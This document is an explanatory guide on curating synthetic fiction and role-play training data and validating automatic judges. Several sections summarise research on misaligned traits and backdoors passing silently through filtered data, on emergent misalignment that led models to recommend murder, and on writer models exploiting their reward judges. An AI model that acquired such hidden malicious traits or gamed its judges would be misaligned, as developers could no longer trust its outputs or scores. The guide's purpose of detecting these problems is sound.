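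If the developer can see the drafting model's probabilities, it can adapt Cooper and colleagues' method to flag suspicious passages without having the book, by looking for long stretches in which the model was almost certain of every word. Many of these would be legal notices, nursery rhymes or ordinary clichés, and a person would have to look up the rest. For a canon such as *Harry Potter*, it is simpler to compare every draft with the books.

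### Traits that pass from one model to another

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's text even when the text is unrelated to that trait. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The researchers call the model that writes the data the teacher and the model that trains on it the student.

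In the main experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that didn't match the strict number format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal did not have this effect. The researchers found similar shifts for other animals and for trees, and when the teacher wrote short computer programs instead of numbers.

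Harmful behaviour could also pass to the student. The teacher in this test was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become malicious after training on insecure code. It wrote out step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers removed every wrong answer and everything that a judge model scored below 78 out of 100 for good intentions, which eliminated 56% of the teacher's output. The student trained on the rest still gave malicious answers, some of which recommended murder, to about 8% of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Students of well-behaved teachers gave malicious answers less than 1% of the time.

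Human inspection did not reveal the hidden trait. Cloud and colleagues set the threshold so that even borderline reasoning looked harmless to them, and they found no sign of the favourite animals in the most common number sequences. A model asked to identify the trait did no better than chance. Putting the data in a model's prompt without training on it had no effect, so a reader probably could not learn to notice the trait.

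Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters θ⁰, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The teacher takes one small training step of size ε to reduce some loss L_T, a measure of error that could reward, for example, a preference for owls:

θ_T = θ⁰ + ε Δθ_T, where Δθ_T = −∇L_T(θ⁰)

The student then takes one step, Δθ_S, towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any data at all. The theorem says that if ε is small enough, either the two steps are exactly perpendicular (Δθ_S · Δθ_T = 0) or

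L_T(θ_S) < L_T(θ⁰).

In other words, the student gets better at what the teacher learned, even if the data has nothing to do with it. The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises squared error. Let J be the matrix that shows how each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's step changes its outputs by about εJΔθ_T, and those changes are what the student tries to copy. Its step is therefore about 2ε times the average of JᵀJΔθ_T, which gives

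Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≈ 2ε × average of ‖JΔθ_T‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. This argument fails if the two models start with different parameters, because the student then mainly learns the differences that existed before the teacher took its step.

The theorem doesn't show how strong the effect will be in practice, because it covers one small training step on the teacher's complete outputs, while the experiments used many steps on filtered samples. But the results fit its condition of a shared starting point. Traits did not pass reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The only different models that passed traits to each other were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same parameters.

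This condition makes some of DeepSeek's data riskier than the rest. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the creative writing and role-play data for V3, which DeepSeek pretrained separately. But R1 started from the same base model as V3 and trained partly on text that V3 had written. There is no evidence that V3 passed on anything unwanted to R1, but the check DeepSeek describes could not have shown whether it did.

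Role-play also resembles the owl experiment in that the developer tells the drafting model to adopt a character. The training examples normally keep the character description in the prompt, so the new model can learn to act like the character only when a prompt asks for it. If the developer removes the description to save space, a model trained on a thousand of Wickham's charming lies is less likely to associate them with him.

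### How far subliminal learning extends

Later experiments have produced differing results on how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf 9% of the time before training. After training, it did so about 50% of the time when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but only 13% of the time without them.

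Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after training a whole model, though a much smaller one. They also found that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
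|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families of model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect is therefore much weaker between different models, but it doesn't vanish. In some of these small models, matching only how often the teacher used each number preserved 40% to 92% of the effect. Earlier work with chat models found that similar changes to the data removed most of the effect.

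Stories can carry a trait in more ways than numbers can. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) favours the explanation that such text still contains faint traces of meaning. If that is right, an exceptionally alert reader might notice some of these traces, but a filter would have to detect, for example, a preference for owls in a story that never mentions owls.

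Some traits seem harder to transmit than others. Researchers can often produce a trait by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that when this didn't work for an animal, such as the raccoon or the giraffe, subliminal learning didn't work either. However, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a tendency to cheat on tasks and a backdoor (behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger) could pass to a student, although the results depended heavily on the set-up.

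The developer can check for this directly by training one copy of the new model on the finished data and another on a different teacher's responses to the same prompts, then comparing the two. It should ask both copies about subjects that don't appear in the data, using the same opening instructions as in training, because Nief and colleagues' results suggest that other instructions could hide the effect. The developer also needs a record of which model wrote each item and what prompt that model received, or it can't tell whether the teacher and student are related.

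### Narrow data with broad effects

The malicious teacher in Cloud and colleagues' experiment came from earlier work on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour beyond the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none.

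A security expert could have rejected every one of those examples. But the researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code with the prompts changed so that the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class, and that model did not become malicious. An annotator who saw only the responses, which were identical in the two sets, could not have told which set was dangerous.

The prompt could matter in the same way in fiction. A swindler's speech is harmless in a play but much less so as a reply to someone asking where to invest their savings. Annotators should see exactly what the model will see in training, including any character description, and should recheck the examples if another team later shortens the prompts.

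Sometimes even an expert checking each item would find nothing to reject. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were living in an earlier century. They also trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. No single fact identified anyone, but together they matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the model adopted his persona.

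That is a particular problem for role-play data, which consists largely of small details about characters. An annotator could correctly approve each of the 90 answers, but someone who saw them all together might guess who they described. It is therefore worth having one person read everything written for a character, even if others have checked each reply.

### Predicting the effect before training

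Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes a way to estimate, before training, how data will change a model's character. The developer chooses a trait, such as sycophancy, prompts the model both to show it and to avoid it, and records the model's internal activity each time. The persona vector v is the average activity when the model shows the trait minus the average when it doesn't.

To score a dataset, the developer compares each training response y with the response y′ that the model would naturally have given to the same prompt x:

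score = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v / ‖v‖

Here *a* is the model's internal activity while it processes a response. A high score predicts that training on the data will strengthen the trait. The subtraction is especially useful for role-play. Any convincing Wickham will sound somewhat deceitful, and the subtraction helps show whether the data makes him more deceitful than the model would have.

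Anthropic's researchers tested this method on two open models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the scores predicted the changes in the models' traits fairly well. On real conversations, the method also flagged examples that a judge model had missed. For instance, some requests for romantic role-play scored high for sycophancy, though a reader might have seen only an affectionate character in them.

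The method requires access to the model's internal activity, and the developer has to choose the traits in advance. A vector for sycophancy won't reveal that a model has learned a preference for owls or answers as if it were the nineteenth century. Any kind of screening can miss something, and Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) found that screened data, including fiction and role-play, could still make a model misaligned.

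For that reason, a developer should also train a trial model on the finished set and ask it for things other than fiction and role-play, such as advice, opinions and ordinary factual answers, then compare its replies with those the model gave before training. People who read a few hundred of these replies may notice a change that nobody could have found by reading the 177,812 approved samples.

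## Using human judgements to train and test automatic judges

People can read a finished dataset once, but reinforcement learning produces new text at every step. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write 1,000-word stories. Their figures imply that the best result took roughly 150,000 scored stories. At ten minutes a story, reading them would take people 25,000 hours and cost $875,000 at $35 an hour. The next model would write different stories, so people would have to do the reading again.

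Developers therefore leave most of this reading to an automatic judge, a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a person. People can still label the examples the judge learns from, write its instructions, or check its judgements. People do all of these jobs in some projects and almost none in others, so when a developer mentions "human preferences", it is worth finding out which job the humans did.

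### How the judges work

The traditional reward model gives each text a single number. To train it, the developer collects preference pairs and assumes that the chance of a person choosing text A over text B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible, by minimising −ln P(chosen text beats rejected text) over all the pairs. Suppose a witty reply from Elizabeth Bennet scores 2 and the flat one scores 1. The formula gives the witty reply a 73% chance of winning. If annotators choose it nine times out of ten, training pushes the gap between the scores towards ln 9, or about 2.2.

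This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. We can therefore use the scores to rank drafts but not to set a pass mark. Like averages, they also hide disagreements in taste.

A generative reward model writes an analysis, which a person can check, before giving its verdict. When judging Elizabeth's remark about the elopement, for example, the model might infer that she can't know about it yet. But the verdict doesn't always come from the written analysis.

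A judge can also follow a rubric, scoring each criterion separately. The usual way to combine the results is a weighted average:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here c is the score on a criterion and w is its weight. A developer can change a rubric in minutes without retraining the judge. But in an average, strengths can make up for faults that should disqualify a reply. If Elizabeth's reply is short, consistent and witty but reveals the elopement, it meets three of four equally weighted criteria and scores 75%. It would be better to reject replies with factual faults and average only the scores on matters of taste.

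### What DeepSeek did after V3

DeepSeek used automatic judges for V3. It trained a reward model to score creative writing, among other tasks, using preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 also gave feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, judging each answer several times and taking a vote.

On RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for testing judges, V3 chose the preferred answer 87.0% of the time with one vote and 89.6% with six. Voting raised its score on reasoning from 84.3% to 89.2%, but its score on ordinary chat stayed at 96.9%. Voting removes occasional errors, but it probably won't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for stories about lighthouses.

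DeepSeek went further with V4, which it released on April 23, 2026, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro* (2026). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes dropping reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained judges its own responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but doesn't specify how many, whether any concern fiction, or who wrote the rubrics.

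The judge's preferences can also pass from one model to another. DeepSeek used this method to train specialist models for separate domains, then trained one final model to imitate more than ten of them. If a writing specialist learned from its judge to end every story with a sunrise, the final model would learn to do it too.

The case for letting a model judge itself is that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested this by having a model write several stories for a prompt and pick its favourite through pairwise comparisons. They define the gap between judging and writing as

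gap = average quality of the story the model picks − average quality of a single draft.

The gap was positive with as few as two drafts to choose from, and it grew with more drafts and with a larger model. GPT-5.2 measured the quality, so this is evidence that one model's choices score well when another model judges them. Zhang's work on hidden facts in role-play suggests a similar gap, because most of the models that leaked a secret could state correctly, out of character, what the character had perceived.

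But the argument applies only to faults that the model can recognise. A model that has never learned when Elizabeth hears about the elopement will get the timing wrong and then approve the mistake.

DeepSeek still used people to test V4 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, such as drafting a marketing proposal. Annotators compared its work with Claude Opus 4.6's without knowing which model had written which. The company used people because it found that automated metrics usually miss the nuances of open-ended work. For creative writing in Chinese, it reports that V4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing quality in 77.5% of comparisons and on following instructions in 60.0%. On the most demanding prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 won 52.0% of comparisons and V4 won 45.9%. DeepSeek doesn't identify who or what judged the creative writing, which matters a great deal because V4 was trained to satisfy an automatic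 judge.

### How often judges pick the right story

Xia and colleagues used their 1,133 sets of four stories to test judges. A judge scores a point when it gives its highest mark to the story the benchmark counts as best, so random choice would score 25%.

| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| QRM, a reward model for general chat | 14.9% |
| WQRM, a reward model for writing quality | 24.0% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |
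| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o, the best existing judge | 66.3% |
| StoryReward-Qwen, the researchers' own reward model | 75.0% |

Four of the eight existing reward models did worse than chance. One of the four, WQRM, came from Chakrabarty and colleagues' work with professional writers' edits. Even training on expert judgements of paragraphs didn't make it a useful judge of whole stories. The existing judges did especially badly on the 509 sets where the right answer was the human-written story, because they tended to rank the models' stories higher.

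A judge that could recognise human writing but could not assess quality would get all 509 of those sets right, plus a quarter of the other 624 by guessing. It would score 665 out of 1,133, or 58.7%, which is higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

StoryReward may owe part of its lead to favouring features of human prose. It was trained on about 100,000 pairs, and in around 30,000 of them the better text was a human story and the worse one was a rewrite that a model had deliberately made worse. The researchers found that the stories it chose had more uneven sentence lengths than the benchmark's preferred stories. They suspect that it treats this unevenness as a sign of quality because it is typical of human prose.

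The training set contains little direct human judgement. In about 6,000 pairs, people wrote both stories and the more widely read one counted as better, which measures popularity. In another 10,000, two models continued a human story, and the text by the model that had seen the author's real continuation counted as better. In the rest, more than half of the total, either a model judged the pair or the larger model's story counted as better.

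A further test is more convincing because Llama 3.1 70B wrote all the stories, so recognising human authorship couldn't help the judges. It wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators ranked them independently, and a senior annotator settled any differences. Each judge then picked one story per premise. StoryReward's pick ranked below the other judge's in less than 30% of comparisons.

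In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested their judge on 500 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters. Their best generative reward model agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the Bradley-Terry model's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

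To train the judge, the researchers began with more than 4,000 pairs for which screenwriters had recorded only their choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared each pair twice, with the stories in opposite orders, and explained its verdicts. The researchers kept the explanation only if Gemini agreed with the screenwriter both times, which left about 1,400 examples for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts on the remaining pairs, and on extra pairs where several models had all agreed. (An appendix describes the preference data as machine-labelled, which doesn't fit this account well.)

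The small number of surviving examples implies that Gemini was very sensitive to the order of the stories. It was right in both orders for about 35% of the pairs. If it was right 60% of the time overall, as on the test set, then the share of pairs where its verdict flipped, b, satisfies

0.35 + b/2 = 0.60,

because a flipping judge is right in exactly one of the two orders. So b is about 50%. It would then have been consistently wrong on another 15%, which means that even its consistent verdicts matched the screenwriter's only 70% of the time. This assumes that the two sets of pairs were equally hard, but it's a good reason to run every comparison in both orders.

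A judge that is right two times out of three is unreliable on any single story, but it can still be useful in training, where random errors partly cancel out. Li and colleagues used their judge to train a 72-billion-parameter story model. On 300 new prompts, people preferred the model's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1% of the time and preferred Gemini's 25.4% of the time; the rest were ties. They also preferred the model's stories 62.7% of the time over those from a model trained the same way with the Bradley-Terry judge.

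### Learning from a few expert readings

A developer may be able to afford a few thousand careful readings by an expert. Ye and Benton studied how to use them, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for the human expert. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, wrote the stories, and another copy of it served as the everyday judge. After some training, Opus read a sample of the new stories, scored each out of 100 and wrote detailed comments. The researchers used this feedback to improve the judge, then resumed training.

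Training the writer directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points. The researchers measured each cheaper method by how much of this improvement it recovered:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

The sample sizes below are approximate, and the hours show what the work would take a person at ten minutes a story.

| Method | Share recovered | Stories the expert scored | Hours for a person |
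|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without expert feedback | 8% | A few, to decide when to stop | – |
| Judge with rubrics revised from feedback | up to 35% | 3,000 | 500 |
| Judge fine-tuned on feedback | about 80% | 7,500 | 1,250 |
| Judge fine-tuned on more feedback | 100% | 50,000 | 8,300 |
| Expert scores everything | 100% | 150,000 | 25,000 |

At $35 an hour, 1,250 hours would cost about $44,000, which is cheap for most of the benefit. But a human expert would probably need more than ten minutes to write such detailed comments, and would charge more. The comments were also essential, because judges fine-tuned only on the expert's scores were much easier for the writer to exploit.

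The experiment may overstate how well the method works, because two language models probably share more assumptions about good prose than a language model and a novelist do. No person scored the stories, so it also can't show whether readers would like them. Even training on the expert's own scores eventually made the writer's stories much less varied, and the researchers had to decide by hand when to stop training.

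### What "validated by humans" can mean

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used automatic judges to train a model to reflect on its drafts and revise them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics. To validate them, the researchers had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 score 100 responses, half of them creative writing. Three human experts then read each judge's scores and reasons, and the researchers counted an evaluation as aligned if the experts agreed with both. On creative writing, 88% to 91% of evaluations were aligned, depending on the judge, with an average of 89.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that such scoring reliably approximates human judgement.

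The experts showed only that they found the judges' verdicts acceptable. Suppose an expert would give one story 6 out of 10 and another 8, and accepts any score within a point of their own. If a judge gives both stories 7 with a sensible explanation, the expert will approve both verdicts, even if the judge can't identify the better story. We can't tell whether the three judges did this from their average scores for general quality, which were between 7.05 and 7.35 out of 10. The experts also saw the verdicts before forming their own, which tends to make people more likely to agree.

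*ANIMASK*, the study of model-played characters, used a harder test. Annotators judged the items without seeing the automatic judge's verdicts, and the judge then had to match the annotators as well as they matched one another. With three annotators, a developer can apply the same rule in four steps:

1. Have the annotators and the judge assess the same items separately.
2. Calculate kappa, or another measure of agreement, for each of the three pairs of people, and average the results.
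3. Calculate it between the judge and each person, and average those results.
4. Use the judge only for questions on which the second average is at least as high as the first.

A judge's agreement with people has to be compared with people's agreement with one another separately for each question. In *ANIMASK*, human agreement was 0.87 on characters' knowledge but only 0.44 on persona, so a judge whose agreement with people was 0.6 on both would pass on persona and fail on knowledge. The required score is lower where people disagree more, because their disagreement limits how well any judge can match them. The annotators had written the study themselves, so they may have agreed with one another more than outsiders would.

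A developer can't compare R2-Write's 89% with a kappa of 0.44 and conclude that R2-Write's judge is better. The 89% is some evidence that the judge's comments would be reasonable feedback for a writer, while the *ANIMASK* test is evidence that its judge could replace one annotator on a particular question.

People can also validate the finished model instead of the judge. Motwani and colleagues had three professional annotators compare 500 pairs of stories each, one from the original Qwen3-4B and one from the version they had trained with an automatic judge. The annotators preferred the trained version 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If they had shared only a general 70.5% preference for the new model, and not a view of the individual stories, they would have been unanimous about

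0.705³ + 0.295³ ≈ 38%

of the time. The annotators were clearly responding to real differences between the stories. Qwen3-4B is a small model, though, and some of its stories may have been easy to beat.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can choose the same text as a person for a different reason. Suppose annotators prefer a reply in which a character knows only what she should, and that reply is also longer. A judge that always prefers longer replies will agree with them, and a model trained on its scores will learn to write needlessly long replies. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* addresses this problem by collecting annotators' comments as well as their choices.

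Xia and colleagues first trained StoryReward with human stories as the preferred texts and model-written stories as the rejected ones. The resulting judge scored below 30% on their benchmark. They suspect it relied on surface differences between human and model prose. That can't be the whole explanation, because a judge that had learned to recognise human prose in general should have scored nearly 59%. It may have learned quirks of the particular stories it was trained on.

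In Li and colleagues' project, Gemini wrote the explanations used to train the generative judge, and the researchers kept them because the verdicts were right. The judge therefore learned to give plausible reasons for a screenwriter's choice, which may not have been the screenwriter's own reasons. The screenwriters wrote down why they preferred one story in each of the 500 test pairs, but the reported accuracy compares only the choices. Checking the judge's reasons against theirs would be a much better test. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes supervising the judge's evaluation process during training, as well as its verdicts.

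A developer without thousands of written explanations can test a judge on pairs of replies that differ in one respect. For example, the developer could take a good reply from Elizabeth and replace one sentence with the remark about the elopement, keeping the length and style the same. If the judge no longer prefers the right version, its earlier success came from something else. A second set of pairs should have the same content at different lengths, and the judge should not strongly prefer either version.

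### Qualities that are hard to put in a rubric

Rubrics also work less well for qualities that people recognise but a model can't easily describe, such as the "comic voice" in Spangher, Ho and colleagues' study. Annotators may reliably prefer the Elizabeth who sounds like Austen's, while a judge whose rubric rewards "a witty, ironic voice" may give full marks to any character who makes a joke.

Ye and Benton got mixed results from showing the judge examples instead of describing the quality. When they put five of the expert's graded stories in the judge's prompt, the writer learned to exploit the judge sooner than it did with a rubric. Giving the judge separate examples for each story topic worked better and recovered about 35% of the possible improvement, the same as the best rubrics, but it required around 5,000 expert samples. Fine-tuning the judge worked best, probably because it could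 learn from far more examples than fit in a prompt.

For a quality like comic voice, a developer should probably collect several thousand expert verdicts with comments and fine-tune the judge on them. A developer who can't afford that would do better to leave the quality out of the rubric and have people check it, because a vague criterion that rewards the wrong thing is worse than none.

### Why a good judge gets worse during training

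A judge's errors matter more as the writer gets better at earning high scores. Suppose a story's score is its true quality plus an error, each varying independently around its average in the usual bell curve. If a story scores an amount d above average, its expected quality is above average by only

d × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error),

where V is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, a story that scores 2 points above average is likely to be only 1 point better. Choosing the highest-scoring drafts therefore means choosing the judge's mistakes along with the good stories. Reinforcement learning goes further, because it teaches the writer to produce more texts of the kind that the judge overrates.

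Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence or character development. The stories kept improving on that criterion for the full 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell. When they used a complete but fixed rubric, the judge's scores rose almost to the maximum, while the stories' win rate against the original model levelled off at between 55% and 65%. Those stories also repeated more phrases, and a few contained stray words in other languages.

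Their remedy was to add a criterion every 100 steps, giving the newest one half the weight and dividing the other half equally among the earlier ones. A frozen copy of the original model compared eight drafts with one another on each active criterion, and a draft's reward was the weighted share of comparisons it won. Quality kept rising past 1,000 steps, and GPT-5.2 eventually preferred the new stories to the original model's in 73.9% of comparisons.

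Comparing drafts accounted for most of that gain. The win rate was 69.6% with comparisons and all the criteria present from the start, and 55.7% with a growing rubric but no comparisons. The measured improvement also depended on the evaluation method. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the new stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but when it scored stories separately against a rubric, the average score fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0.

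Ye and Benton updated the judge during training. Revising its rubric helped the first time but added little after that, because a few new sentences couldn't correct a judge that the writing model had already learned to exploit. Regularly fine-tuning the judge on the expert's assessments of the latest stories remained much more effective. They also found that a writing model was difficult to repair once it had exploited the judge too heavily, so developers need to notice the problem early and keep older versions of the model to return to.

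### When a person should still read

Before relying on an automatic judge, a developer should compare its verdicts with human judgements of the developer's own drafts. Two or three annotators can assess a few hundred drafts without seeing the judge's verdicts. Reading 300 drafts takes each annotator about 50 hours, which costs $1,750 per annotator at $35 an hour. The developer still needs this test if the judge agrees with people on a public benchmark, because the benchmark's stories may come from other models and genres. The developer should repeat the test when it changes the drafting model, the language or the kind of story.

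During reinforcement learning, people should regularly compare new stories with older ones without knowing which are which. When Ye and Benton trained against judges guided by rubrics, they had the expert check 100 stories every 50 steps. Each check would take a person about 17 hours and cost $580. The highest-scoring stories deserve extra attention because the judge's worst mistakes are concentrated among them. If the judge's scores are rising but the readers see no improvement, the developer should stop training and fix the judge.

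For SFT data, the judge can sort drafts and leave the difficult decisions to people. A person should review any pair whose verdict changes when the texts are swapped, any draft that the judge rates highly but can't clearly justify, and anything that might break the content policy on minors. People also need to read a random sample of the drafts that the judge accepted with high confidence. If they read only the doubtful ones, they will miss its confident errors, such as approving Elizabeth's remark about the elopement every time.
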